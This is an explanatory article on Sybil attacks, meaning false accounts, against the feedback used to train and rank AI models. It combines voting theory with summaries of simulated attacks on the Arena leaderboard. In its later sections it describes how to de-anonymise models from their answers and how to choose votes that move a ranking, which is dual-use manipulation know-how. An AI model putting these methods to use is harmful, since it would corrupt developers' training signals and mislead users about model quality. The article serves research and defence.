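# Sybil attacks and fake identities in crowd feedback used to shape AI systems

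## What is a Sybil attack on AI feedback?

In a Sybil attack, one actor uses many accounts in a system that treats each account as a separate person. AI developers are exposed to these attacks because they use many people's opinions to decide how their systems behave. They collect ratings from users, pay people to compare answers, watch public leaderboards where visitors vote for the better of two models, and sometimes ask the public what rules a model should follow. A feedback channel is any route by which many people's ratings, votes, labels or comments reach a developer.

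An operator is a person or organisation that controls a set of accounts. It can use them to pose as a crowd on a feedback channel. Each account in the set that passes for an independent participant is a false account. The operator might want to make a company's model look better than it is, or to make the model say things it otherwise would not.

### Where the term comes from

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* introduced the name to computer security in 2002. The paper described a weakness of peer-to-peer networks, in which ordinary computers store and process data for one another without a central server. Brian Zill, Douceur's colleague at Microsoft Research, had suggested the name, after a book about a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder. Members of an earlier mailing list on cryptography had called the attack "pseudospoofing", but that term did not catch on.

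Peer-to-peer networks protect a file by keeping copies of it on several machines, which works only if the machines are actually separate. Douceur therefore distinguished an entity, the actual participant, from an identity, the name under which that participant appears to others. A computer on the network can detect only identities, so if one entity presents ten of them, ten supposedly independent copies of a file may all sit on one disk. An AI developer has the same problem when it wants to know about people (the entities) but sees only accounts (the identities).

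Douceur's main claim is that without a trusted central authority to vouch that each identity belongs to a different entity, false identities always remain possible, except under conditions that no large system can meet. If a network instead sets every newcomer a task that uses up a scarce resource, such as a computing puzzle with a time limit, an entity with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ten. The network also has to test everybody at the same moment, since otherwise one entity can solve a puzzle and then reuse its machine to join again and again under new names. If the network relies on existing members to vouch for new ones, and requires some number of vouchers for each, an operator who gets that many identities accepted can vouch for an unlimited number of others.

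These methods work only if all participants have nearly identical resources, the whole system checks all identities at the same time, and more vouchers are required than there are dishonest participants in the system. Douceur thought these conditions could not be justified as assumptions or achieved in practice.

Douceur's proofs concern computers, but much of the reasoning carries over to people at a sign-up page. A website that asks each new visitor to solve a picture puzzle is setting a resource test, but it tests visitors one at a time, so a patient person can pass it a hundred times in an afternoon. The analogy is weaker for his assumption that no trusted authority vouches for identities, because an AI developer controls its own sign-up page and could demand proof from an authority it trusts. Services often rely on an authority without realizing it. One of Douceur's examples was a storage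 system that identified machines partly by their internet addresses, and so depended on the organizations that assign them. A service that accepts a phone number as the sign of a distinct person depends in the same way on phone companies, which never promised to give each person only one number.

Machine-learning researchers adopted the term for attacks on their own systems. Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2023), in *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning*, study networks in which many devices jointly train a model. An attacker in such a network corrupts the data on one device, then adds fake devices to give the corrupted contribution more weight. Attacks on human feedback work the same way. The attacker submits poisoned ratings, which are meant to push a model towards the attacker's goal regardless of the answer's quality, and uses fake accounts to give those ratings more weight.

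### Four kinds of feedback channel

The most familiar channel is the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that chatbot users click to rate an answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, included a new training signal drawn from these ratings. The updated model flattered users so much that OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, and thought the ratings had probably made things worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Nobody has suggested that false accounts played a part, but the episode shows that ratings can change a widely used model through training. OpenAI also considers ratings from small trials when deciding whether to release an update, and good trial results helped persuade it to release this one despite some expert testers' doubts.

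According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a user who has opted out of training and then rates an answer allows the company to train on the entire conversation. Similarly, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that when a user rates one of Claude's answers, the company stores the conversation for up to five years, may train on it, and removes the link to the user's ID before use. Removing that link protects privacy, but it also means that, unless some filter has run earlier, a hundred ratings from one account cannot be told apart during training from a hundred ratings from a hundred people.

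Paid annotation works on a much smaller scale. Developers hire people to write example answers or compare a model's answers, then train on the results. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports a team of about 40 contractors, whom OpenAI chose partly through a screening test. An operator would have found it harder to join this team than to sign up on an open website. But each place on the team carried a lot of influence. If the 40 shared the work equally, one person holding two places would have supplied 5% of the labels.

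Anyone can vote on an open leaderboard. A prominent one, Arena, grew out of a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was previously called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. By January 2024, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, had counted about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. The votes reach developers mostly through the ranking. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, point out that such rankings affect which models people use, how much publicity and funding companies attract, and eventually their revenue. Feedback also reaches developers more directly because, according to Arena's *FAQ*, they can test unreleased models on visitors under code names, and Arena shares conversation data with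 them.

In a public consultation, a developer asks people to comment or vote on how a model should behave, then uses the replies to write or revise the model's rules. The feedback affects the model indirectly, through those rules. OpenAI, for instance, publishes a set of rules called the Model Spec and considers whether answers comply with it when choosing what to reward in training. Fake accounts can influence a consultation even if nobody counts the replies, because a reader who keeps seeing the same opinion will tend to assume that many people hold it.

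### How votes turn into scores

The first two channels feed preference tuning, which trains a model using people's ratings of answers. As OpenAI describes it, the model writes several responses to a prompt, a reward signal rates each one, and the training program adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

People cannot read and rate every response that training requires, so developers commonly build a reward model, a second model that predicts human preferences. They start from pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. To turn these pairs into scores they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from statistics that Arena also uses for its rankings. It gives each option a score *s* and assumes that the probability of a person preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

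$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If A and B have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen, and A's chance approaches 100% as its score rises further above B's. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. The options are AI models on a leaderboard and answers in a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that training a reward model pushes the score of the answer a person chose above the score of the one they rejected.

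Suppose 1,000 people compare models A and B, and A wins by 520 votes to 480. The fitted scores reproduce A's 52% share, which puts A ahead by ln(520/480), or about 0.08. If an operator then adds 50 false votes for B, the count becomes 520 to 530 and the difference becomes ln(520/530), or about −0.02. B now leads, although 520 of the 1,000 real people prefer A. The false votes make up less than 5% of the new total, and 41 would have been enough to put B ahead.

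A careful leaderboard would have treated A's lead as inconclusive. With 1,000 votes, the 95% margin of error on the difference in scores is about 0.12, which is larger than the lead. The method Chiang and colleagues describe ranks one model above another only if their ranges of uncertainty do not overlap. This gives some protection against small attacks. But the calculation treats false votes as honest data, so an operator who keeps voting both moves the result and narrows the margin of error around it.

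The formula has a term for each model but none for the voter, so the scores come out the same whether 530 people voted for B once each or one person voted for B 530 times. Arena tells visitors that they may vote as often as they like, so in principle one account could cast all 50 of the false votes. Spreading them over 50 accounts makes each account look ordinary. Chiang and colleagues had already proposed a test that compares the votes from one internet address with the historical pattern, but an operator with many accounts and addresses leaves such a test very few votes to examine at each address.

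### Misreporting, false accounts and organised groups

Even without false accounts, people may distort feedback by rating dishonestly from their only account. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining many people's preferences, calls this strategic annotation, in which raters may choose labels they believe will benefit them. The chapter connects the problem to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem in voting theory. Roughly, if any of three or more options can win, every voting rule either lets a single voter decide or sometimes rewards a voter for lying. Work such as *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) addresses the problem for preference tuning. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) report that even a single ordinary user could plant lasting false claims in a model through prompts and votes.

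Lying about a preference is a different problem from a Sybil attack. When there are only two options, A and B, a person who prefers B gains nothing by voting for A, but still has a reason to open a second account and vote for B again.

A result in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) helps to make the difference exact. It concerns preference tuning that pools everyone's ratings without regard to who gave them. Under the paper's assumptions, the pooled feedback affects the model as a weighted average of the effects that each participant's reported preferences would have had alone. Participants can gain influence by exaggerating how strongly they feel, so misreporting does pay in this setting. Yet someone who exaggerates alters only her own term in the average. In a pool of 1,000 equally weighted accounts, that is a thousandth of the total. An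 operator with 50 of the accounts fills in 50 of the terms, and can exaggerate in every one of them. (Whether a different counting rule could take away this advantage is a separate question.)

Suppose a patients' association asks its members to take part in a consultation on how chatbots should discuss medication. The developer receives 1,500 comments from members within two days, many of them nearly identical because members pasted in wording that the association suggested. This is not a Sybil attack, even though a clumsy one would look the same, because each of the 1,500 accounts belongs to a different person who commented only once.

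The developer may still worry that patients with strong views have crowded out everyone else. This concern about representation is fair, and it also arises with small, carefully chosen groups. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on the pooled labels of an unrepresentative group of contractors does not follow society's preferences. A developer can respond by seeking out the people who are missing or giving over-represented groups less weight. Deleting the association's comments as fraud would discard the real opinions of people who had only organised.

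Bought accounts make it much harder to tell real accounts from false ones. A bought account is one that a real person opened or verified and then sold or rented to an operator, and there is a market for them. That person may have a genuine passport and no other account, so a sign-up check can work perfectly and still let the account through. Under the definition used here, the account becomes false when the operator starts running it alongside others, because what matters is who controls it at the time of voting, regardless of who opened it.

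Some cases are still hard to classify. Someone who accepts five dollars to vote as instructed from her own account still casts the vote herself. This is closer to vote-buying than to a Sybil attack, though a leaderboard would record the same vote if she had rented out the account for the day. The association's members also followed someone else's suggestion. They were free to ignore it, and presumably some did, but a developer can't tell that from a list of accounts and votes.

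## Can a counting rule remove the advantage of extra accounts?

Some counting rules make false accounts useless even when a developer cannot tell them from real ones, but the results barely depend on how many people hold each view. Rules that do respond to those numbers can limit what an operator gains from false accounts, provided something outside the rule keeps down the number of such accounts.

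### How extra accounts act on common rules

Suppose a developer asks 100 people whether its chatbot should keep its current policy on medication questions or adopt a new one. Sixty prefer the current policy and 40 the new one. Under majority rule, an operator who wants the new policy needs 21 false votes to win by 61 to 60.

Some questions call for a number instead. Suppose five people rate how cautious the chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and the developer adopts the median, or middle answer. If they answer 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8, the median is 5. The person who answered 8 would like a higher result, but answering 10 wouldn't help her, because her answer is already above the median. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, note that the median never rewards lying in cases like this one, where everybody prefers results closer to their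 own favourite. However, if she opens four more accounts and answers 10 from each, the answers become 2, 3, 5, 7, 8, 10, 10, 10 and 10. The median is now 8, the result she wanted, so a rule that never rewards lying through one account can still reward opening more.

Square-root weighting, also known as quadratic voting, does even worse. Each participant has a budget of credits, and the number of votes she casts on a question is the square root of the credits she spends on it. This lets people show that they care strongly about something, but each additional vote takes more credits than the last. A person who spends 100 credits from one account gets 10 votes. If she splits them evenly among ten accounts, each account gets about 3.16 votes, for a total of about 31.6. In general, splitting a budget evenly over *k* accounts multiplies its votes by the square root of *k*. If the service gives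 every new account its own 100 credits, ten accounts get 100 votes.

Any rule with diminishing returns rewards splitting credits across accounts in this way. A developer could remove this advantage by selling the credits and making votes proportional to them, since 100 credits would then give the same influence through one account or fifty. But the result would measure money rather than the people the developer wanted to learn about. Douceur's resource tests for computer networks had the same limitation.

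### Rules under which a second account never helps

A rule is false-name-proof if nobody gains by taking part through more than one account, whatever they want and whatever everyone else does. For a vote between two options, A and B, Wagman and Conitzer express this as an inequality. Let *x*<sub>A</sub> and *x*<sub>B</sub> be the numbers of votes that other people cast for each option, and let *P*<sub>A</sub> be the probability that A wins, since a rule may leave part of the decision to chance. Consider someone who prefers A and could cast *t*<sub>A</sub> votes for A and *t*<sub>B</sub> votes for B. If extra accounts are free, the rule is false-name-proof when

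$$P_A(x_A + 1,\; x_B) \;\ge\; P_A(x_A + t_A,\; x_B + t_B)$$

for all values of *x*<sub>A</sub> and *x*<sub>B</sub>, every *t*<sub>A</sub> of at least 1 and every *t*<sub>B</sub> of at least 0, and when the same holds with A and B swapped. In words, one sincere vote does at least as well as any bundle of votes containing it. Majority rule fails, as the 21 false votes showed.

A developer would also want participation, meaning that nobody does better by not voting. In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer (2007) calls a rule anonymity-proof if it has both properties. He identifies every such rule that treats all votes alike and all options alike.

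With two options, these requirements mean that the size of a majority has no effect once each option has at least one vote. Participation implies that one more vote for A cannot lower A's chance of winning. False-name-proofness implies that once a person has voted for A, a second vote from her cannot raise it. Because the rule treats all votes alike, her second vote must have the same effect as someone else's first. So no vote for A after the first changes the chances, and the same is true of B. A result of 60 to 40 must therefore give the same chances as 1 to 1. Since the rule also treats the options alike, those chances are 50% each.

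The most responsive rule that gives no advantage to extra accounts picks an option if it receives every vote and otherwise flips a coin. As Wagman and Conitzer point out, it flips the coin even when the vote is 100 to 1. The rule can reflect whether a view has any support, but if it responded to the amount of support, an operator would have a reason to add more accounts.

When there are more than two options, people rank them, and Conitzer's result allows only rules of the following form. With some fixed probability, the rule picks an option at random. Otherwise it draws two options at random. If every voter prefers the same one of the two, that option wins, and if not, a fair coin decides. Under such a rule, an option can lose even when everyone ranks it first. Suppose everyone ranks A first, B second and C third. Even if the fixed probability is zero, B wins a third of the time, because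 one draw in three pairs B with C and leaves A out.

*On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) notes that Conitzer's result already excludes every false-name-proof rule that treats the options alike and leaves nothing to chance, and it proves related impossibilities from a weaker version of false-name-proofness. The paper also describes a result by Fioravanti and Massó that looks more hopeful. It applies when a group can choose any number of items from a list and a person's opinion of one item doesn't depend on which others the group picks. A consultation on a list of proposed rules for a chatbot might be an example. False-name-proof rules without chance do exist in this setting, but only two of them also give voters no reason to lie, treat the items alike and leave every outcome possible. One adopts an item if anybody votes for it, and the other adopts it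 only if everybody does. An operator gains nothing from a second account under either rule, because one account is enough to force an item through under the first or block it under the second.

### When extra accounts cost something

Conitzer's result assumes that extra accounts are free. Wagman and Conitzer asked what changes if each extra vote costs an amount *c*, measured as a fraction of what it is worth to the voter for her side to win. The rule now has to ensure only that the benefit of extra votes never exceeds their cost. For two options, the best such rule gives A, when it is ahead and B has at least one vote, a chance of

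$$P_A = \min\left\{1,\; \tfrac{1}{2} + c\,(x_A - x_B)\right\}$$

and lets an option win outright if it has every vote. Each extra vote costs *c* and raises the chance of winning by at most *c*, so it never pays. If *c* is 0.01, an option leading by 60 to 40 wins with a probability of 70%. Somebody on the losing side who bought 21 votes would raise her side's chance from 30% to 51%, a gain of 0.21, and would spend 0.21 to do it. Wagman and Conitzer proved that no other rule with the required properties ever gives the leader a better chance.

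With a higher cost, the rule behaves more like majority rule. At a *c* of 0.15, a lead of 5 to 4 gives a 65% chance of winning, and a lead of 5 to 2 gives 95%. Once *c* reaches one half, the rule is identical to majority rule. Even with a low cost, the rule leaves the result to chance only when the lead is smaller than 1/(2*c*) votes. Such close results are rare in large electorates, and Wagman and Conitzer showed that the probability of choosing the option most people prefer approaches 100% as the number of voters grows, a far better result than when extra accounts are free. Wagman and Conitzer (2014), in *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives*, later extended the approach to arbitrary costs.

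But *c* depends on what the operator stands to gain as well as on the price of an account. Suppose winning a vote is worth 100,000 dollars to a company and an account costs one dollar. Then *c* is 0.00001, and the rule must decide partly by chance whenever the lead is under 50,000 votes. In a 60 to 40 vote, the leader would have a 50.02% chance of winning. The developer would also have to set *c* for the most motivated operator it expects, and it probably doesn't know how much that operator stands to gain.

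The guarantee also disappears if people share the cost. In a 2–2 tie with *c* at 0.15, if both supporters of A agree to buy one extra vote each, A's chance rises from 50% to 80%. Each supporter gains 0.30 and pays only 0.15. Wagman and Conitzer found the best rule that resists such groups, but it is much less responsive. With *c* at 0.01, it gives an option with a 60 to 40 lead a 50.4% chance of winning. Even in very large electorates, the rule goes against the majority at least 40% of the time if *c* is 0.1 and each voter prefers A with a probability between one third and two thirds.

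### Caps and reputation scores

A developer could cap each account's influence instead of redesigning the vote. This is a sensible precaution on a site where visitors may vote as often as they like. But an operator's maximum influence is the cap multiplied by the number of accounts she controls, so the cap limits her only as far as something else limits how many accounts she can control.

Caps can even leave false accounts with more influence than the same number of real people. Early visitors to Chatbot Arena cast fewer than three votes each on average. With a cap of ten votes per account, 50 false accounts voting to the limit would cast 500 votes, about as many as 190 average visitors. A lower cap would narrow the gap but also discard votes from real people who vote often from one account.

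A developer might instead give more weight to accounts that other accounts trust. For example, it could let users endorse one another's ratings and calculate a reputation score from the endorsements. Traupman, a computer scientist at Berkeley, explains that a reputation system is symmetric if relabelling the participants would not change the scores, and that every symmetric system is vulnerable in theory to Sybil attacks. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved this in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*.

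If 1,000 real users endorse one another in some complicated pattern, an operator can create 1,000 false accounts that endorse one another in exactly the same pattern. One false account then occupies the same position in the copy as the most trusted real user does in the original. A symmetric measure scores accounts only by their position, so it must give both the same score.

The developer can avoid this by treating some accounts differently from the start. If trust can spread only through endorsements that begin with a few accounts whose owners the developer has checked, the copied network receives none until somebody in the real network endorses one of its members. The calculation then depends on whom the developer chose to trust before counting anything, so in Douceur's terms the developer has become the authority that vouches for identities.

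### Requiring more than a majority

In *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2019), Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon accept that some votes will be false and ask how large a lead a proposal needs before those votes cannot have decided the result. Following *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017), they include the status quo as an option in every vote and keep it if the result is in doubt.

Let *s* be the share of all votes that are false. In the worst case, every false vote supports the proposal. The proposal has a majority among honest voters only if it also receives more than half of the remaining 1 − *s*. The total share of votes it needs is therefore more than

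$$s + \frac{1-s}{2} = \frac{1+s}{2}.$$

This matches the threshold in the paper, which is a simple majority plus half the share of false votes. With a lower threshold, the false votes plus slightly less than half of the honest ones could pass a proposal that most honest voters don't support.

False accounts can also defend the status quo, and in that case the proposal has to reach the threshold on honest votes alone. The most it can get is 1 − *s*, so change is possible only if

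$$1 - s > \frac{1+s}{2}, \quad \text{which gives} \quad s < \frac{1}{3}.$$

From one third upwards, the false accounts can block every change, even if all honest voters want it. The paper reaches the same limit. Well below that limit, the demand on honest voters is already heavy:

| False share of all votes | Share of all votes needed to pass (more than) | Share of honest voters needed if all false accounts vote no (more than) |
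|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52.5% | 55.3% |
| 10% | 55% | 61.1% |
| 20% | 60% | 75% |
| 30% | 65% | 92.9% |
| One third | 66.7% | 100% (impossible) |

In the vote on medication questions, 21 of the 121 votes, or about 17%, came from false accounts. The new policy received 61 votes but would have needed at least 72 under this rule, so the current policy would have stayed in place, as 60 of the 100 honest voters wanted. But if those 60 had wanted the new policy instead, the rule would have blocked it. With the 21 false accounts defending the current policy, the new one would have needed support from at least 72 of the 100 honest voters.

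The supermajority rule is compatible with Conitzer's result. Shahaf and colleagues point out that his result concerns rules that treat all options alike, so it doesn't apply to a model that defaults to the status quo. Their aim is also more modest than false-name-proofness, since under their rule an operator who prefers the status quo still gains from every account she adds.

One assumption behind the guarantee is that the developer knows *s*, or an upper limit on it. Shahaf and colleagues suggest sampling voters at random, judging whether each is genuine (by looking at a Facebook profile, for instance) and adding a margin for error. Bought accounts might pass that inspection, since real people opened them. If the developer believes that 5% of votes are false when the true figure is 20%, it will set the threshold at 52.5%, and a proposal could pass with the support of only about 41% of honest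 voters.

There also has to be a status quo. A consultation on whether to change a chatbot's written rule has one, but a leaderboard comparing two new models and a rater's choice between two new answers do not.

The paper's most demanding assumption, at least for AI feedback, is that every honest participant votes. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, dropped it. They write σ for the share of false accounts and μ for the share of honest people who stay silent, both measured against the whole population including the false accounts. If the silent people could hold any views at all, a rule can protect honest voters from unwanted change and still let them make changes only if

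$$3\sigma + 2\mu < 1.$$

With 10% false accounts, for example, the silent share of the population must be below 35%. (The paper's own numerical examples fall exactly on the limit, so they narrowly fail the condition.) Meir and colleagues proved that no other rule can do better. So if half the population stays silent, no rule can offer both guarantees, even with no false accounts. Online participation is often far below half. Meir and colleagues cite a vote on public spending in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible people took part.

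The condition is easier to meet if the people who vote are a random sample of the honest population. It becomes 3σ + μ < 1, which means that fewer than a third of the votes cast may be false. But people choose when to rate a chatbot's answers, and those who feel strongly may well do it more often, so a developer would need evidence that the sample is random before relying on this version.

Meir and colleagues also showed that one method, adding fictitious votes for the status quo, covers both yes-or-no votes and votes on a number. Suppose the chatbot's current caution level is 2. The five honest answers are again 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8, and four false accounts report 10. If the developer adds four votes for 2, the median falls from 8 to 5, which is the median of the honest answers. But if the false accounts had voted for 2, the median would have stayed at 2 whatever the honest voters did, because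 four false accounts out of nine are more than a third.

### Duplicated answers and duplicated voters

Research on preference tuning has made progress on the related problem of duplicate answers. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) compare a reward model to an election in which raters are the voters and answers are the candidates. They ask what happens if the training data contain several nearly identical answers, whether by accident or on purpose. Ideally, adding a near-copy would barely change the scores, since it adds little information about what people want.

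Standard training, which fits a single Bradley-Terry model to everyone's comparisons, doesn't have this property when raters disagree. It ranks answers by their average win rate against all the other answers in the data. Suppose answer A beats B 60% of the time and beats C 60% of the time, while B beats C 75% of the time. A's average is 60% and B's is 57.5%, so A ranks first. If a copy of C is added, B ranks first even though no rater's preferences have changed. A's average is still 60%, but B's rises to about 63% because its 75% win rate against C now counts twice.

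Procaccia and colleagues correct for this by giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others. They represent each answer as a point in a space where similar answers lie close together, and weight it by the share of the space that is nearer to it than to any other answer. In one of their examples, adding a near-copy of an answer raises the weight from 0.375 for the original alone to only about 0.42 for the pair. They prove that, under their assumptions, this method is robust to near-copies.

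They also tried the weighted method on descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and played raters who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art under standard training, but hardly changed the scores under the weighted method. This was a single artificial example, and they make no claim about how often near-copies cause trouble in real training data.

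The method offers no protection against false accounts because it assumes that the win rates in the data accurately reflect what raters prefer, and false accounts distort those rates. A developer also cannot simply apply the same correction to voters by giving less weight to accounts that vote alike. A nearly identical answer adds little information, but a second person who independently gives the same rating shows that the view has more support, which is what the developer is trying to measure. If 500 real people all prefer the same answer, a rule that treats them as copies of one person discards 499 opinions. To correct for duplicated voters without discarding real opinions, the developer needs evidence about who controls the accounts, which the ratings alone may not contain.

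## How many false votes does it take to move a public ranking of AI models?

In one simulation, 696 targeted votes moved the second-ranked model to first place on a leaderboard built from about 1.7 million votes. An attacker would have needed to go through about 45,000 comparisons to cast them, because most comparisons didn't include the model being promoted. Attacks in later studies wasted fewer comparisons by also using those without that model.

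### Why Arena hides the models' names

Arena picks the two models for each comparison more or less at random and reveals their names only after the visitor votes. It also discards votes if an answer contains its model's name. Without this anonymity, an operator could wait for her favoured model to appear and vote for it every time.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) note in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that leading companies use platforms like Arena to evaluate and design new models. Arena has also published large sets of its votes with the questions and answers. Developers may reuse those questions to test later models, and Fleisig and colleagues warn that questions chosen to favour one model would then keep favouring similar models.

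Anyone can also use the published votes to simulate an attack offline. Researchers add simulated false votes to the published ones, refit the ranking, and see which models move. All the attack studies below used this method, and none involved casting false votes on the live site.

### How an answer reveals its model

Models differ in how long their answers are and in which words and phrases they use most. An operator can collect sample answers beforehand through the developers' own services, then train a program to recognise the model she cares about. Because she chooses the questions she asks on Arena, she can stick to ones for which she already has samples.

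In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested how well a simple classifier could identify each of 22 models from its answers. For each question, they collected 50 answers from the target model and 50 from the others, and trained the classifier on most of them. Using only counts of how often each word appeared, it identified most models with over 95% accuracy on the most revealing types of question. Using only the number of words in an answer, it was 67% to 78% accurate for the models the paper lists, compared with 50% for guessing.

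These classifiers were each trained for a single question, and a site can notice when somebody keeps asking the same thing. Identification is harder with fresh questions. Cho and Kim (2026), in *InterPol*, compared several methods on pairs of answers in which one answer always came from the target. With questions from Arena visitors, word counts picked out GPT-4o's answer only 71% of the time. Cho and Kim did better by training a small language model as the detector and giving it imitations of the target's answers to practise on:

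| Target model | Word counts | InterPol |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 100% |

When the detector could not see the question, its accuracy fell to 88% for GPT-4o and 99% for Gemini, and rose to 98% for Claude. The clues to a model's identity are therefore mostly in the answer itself, and Arena cannot remove them by filtering out names.

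Real comparisons are harder than these tests because usually neither answer comes from the target model. Fleisig and colleagues used a mixture in which a quarter of the answers came from the target. Their most confident guesses were right over 80% of the time for most openly available models, but only about 40% to 50% of the time for OpenAI's models.

Manipulating the ranking is easier for a company promoting its own model. Huang, Nasr and colleagues point out that the company could record everything the model writes and check whether an answer on Arena appears in that record. Arena also tells companies when testing of their models begins and which code names the models will carry. Singh, Nan and colleagues note in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that this policy may make manipulation easier, though they did not study false voting.

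### Votes for a single target

Huang, Nasr and colleagues then simulated an operator who votes only when she thinks she has recognised her target model. They used about 1.7 million stored votes on 129 models and recalculated the ranking after every 1,000 comparisons. They counted votes separately from interactions, which include every comparison the operator requests, even if she doesn't vote on it.

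| Simulated move | Votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd place to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 3rd place to 1st | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| 5th place to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th place to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The two columns differ because models are chosen at random. If every model is equally likely to appear, a given one appears in 2 of every 129 comparisons, or about one in 65. An operator who needs 696 votes must request about 696 × 64.5, or roughly 45,000, comparisons. Newly released models require fewer comparisons per vote because Arena shows them more often.

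The 696 false votes were a tiny share of the 1.7 million in the dataset, but they added about 3.5% to the second-ranked model's own total of 20,071. Suppose, for illustration, that this model had won 70% of its comparisons against opponents that all had the same score. Its Bradley-Terry score would be higher than theirs by ln(0.70/0.30), or about 0.847. Another 696 wins would raise that difference to 0.896. On the scale Arena publishes, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, the gain is about 8 points. The leading models in this dataset were evidently close enough for such a small gain to change the ranking.

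Models with few votes are easier to move. The model in last place had 2,443 votes, and 381 false ones were enough to raise it four places. The fifth-placed model needed about eight times as many for a similar climb. An operator can also use false votes to lower a competitor's rank. Pushing the top model down to second took 557 votes.

The vote counts probably understate how often the operator would vote. The simulation assumed her detector was wrong 5% of the time in either direction. Over 45,000 interactions, false alarms at that rate would produce about 2,200 votes in comparisons that didn't include her target, about three times the 696 votes reported. The reported figures match the number of comparisons in which the target would appear, so they seem to leave out the mistaken votes.

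Huang, Nasr and colleagues told Arena about the weakness in August 2024 and worked with it on defences. When they published in January 2025, Arena said it knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. Successful manipulation might have gone unnoticed, so this is only weak evidence that nobody had tried.

### Votes on other models

An operator who votes only when one particular model appears leaves more than 98% of her comparisons unused. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed that she can also use the other comparisons to change that model's rank, because the rank depends on competitors' scores and a vote on any pair of models can affect the scores of all the others.

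Suppose an operator is promoting model T, which ranks just behind a rival, R. The two have never been compared directly, but each has played 100 matches against a third model, X. T won 60 and R won 62. Relative to X, T's score is ln(60/40), or 0.405, and R's is ln(62/38), or 0.490. If the operator then votes for X over R four times, R's record becomes 62 wins and 42 losses and its score drops to 0.389. T moves ahead of R without receiving any new votes.

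A vote can help T even in a match that includes neither T nor R. If T has mostly played X and R has mostly played a fourth model, Y, a vote for X over Y makes T's opponents look stronger and R's look weaker.

Some of these votes have far more effect than others. The fitted Bradley-Terry scores are those at which each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If the scores give a model a probability *p* of winning a match, the result pushes its score in proportion to

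$$y - p,$$

where *y* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. When a strong model has a 95% chance of beating a weak one, a win pushes its score up by only 0.05 units, while a loss pushes it down by 0.95. An operator therefore gains little by voting for her own model against an opponent it usually beats. She can do much more damage to a rival by voting for a weak opponent against it.

Min and colleagues simulated an operator who tries to identify both models in every comparison and then picks whichever option most helps her target catch the model just above it. They used the same amount of data, about 1.7 million votes on 129 models. By their account, hundreds of rigged votes can be enough to improve a model's rank, whereas an operator who waits for her target may need more than 10,000 comparisons to gain a single place. (What they call votes corresponds to interactions in the study by Huang, Nasr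 and colleagues, so the 696 votes there are not the right comparison.)

Most of their detailed results use 20,000 rigged votes, however. In an idealised test where the operator knew every model's name, this moved targets up by about 10 places on average, compared with 4 when she voted only on the target. They then made the conditions harder:

- When the operator could not identify the models in half the comparisons, the two versions of the new method still gained 4 and 6 places. The target-only methods gained between 0 and 3.
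- When the target never appeared at all, the new method gained 5 or 6 places and the others gained nothing.
- When other users cast 100,000 genuine votes at the same time, the new method still gained 8 or 10.

One of the two versions needs the stored votes, but the other uses only the public leaderboard scores and did almost as well in the idealised test, so withholding the votes would not protect Arena much.

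In these tests, the models' names were at least partly known in advance. In a smaller simulation with 25 models and about 23,000 stored votes, Min and colleagues' program had to work out the names from the answers. The average gains fell to about five places with the stored votes and three without them. Min and colleagues also collected answers from Arena itself, and their program identified the model behind 22 to 30 of every 30 answers, depending on the model and the type of question.

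Cho and Kim tested a simpler way to use more of the comparisons, on a newer set of about 140,000 votes from 2025. Their operator votes for the target model when it appears and otherwise votes against any of the three models that initially led the ranking. Moving a fifth-placed model to first then took 22,200 interactions instead of 45,800. It took more votes, 3,066 instead of 1,618, because the operator voted in many comparisons she would previously have skipped.

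Near the top of the ranking, a better detector made less difference than the choice of which votes to cast. Across several target models, InterPol reduced the interactions needed by about 19% on average compared with earlier detectors, but moving a model from fifth to first took exactly as many as with simple word counts. InterPol helped more with a model starting in 45th place, which needed 64,700 interactions to reach first instead of 85,200.

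### How far a tenth of the votes can move a model

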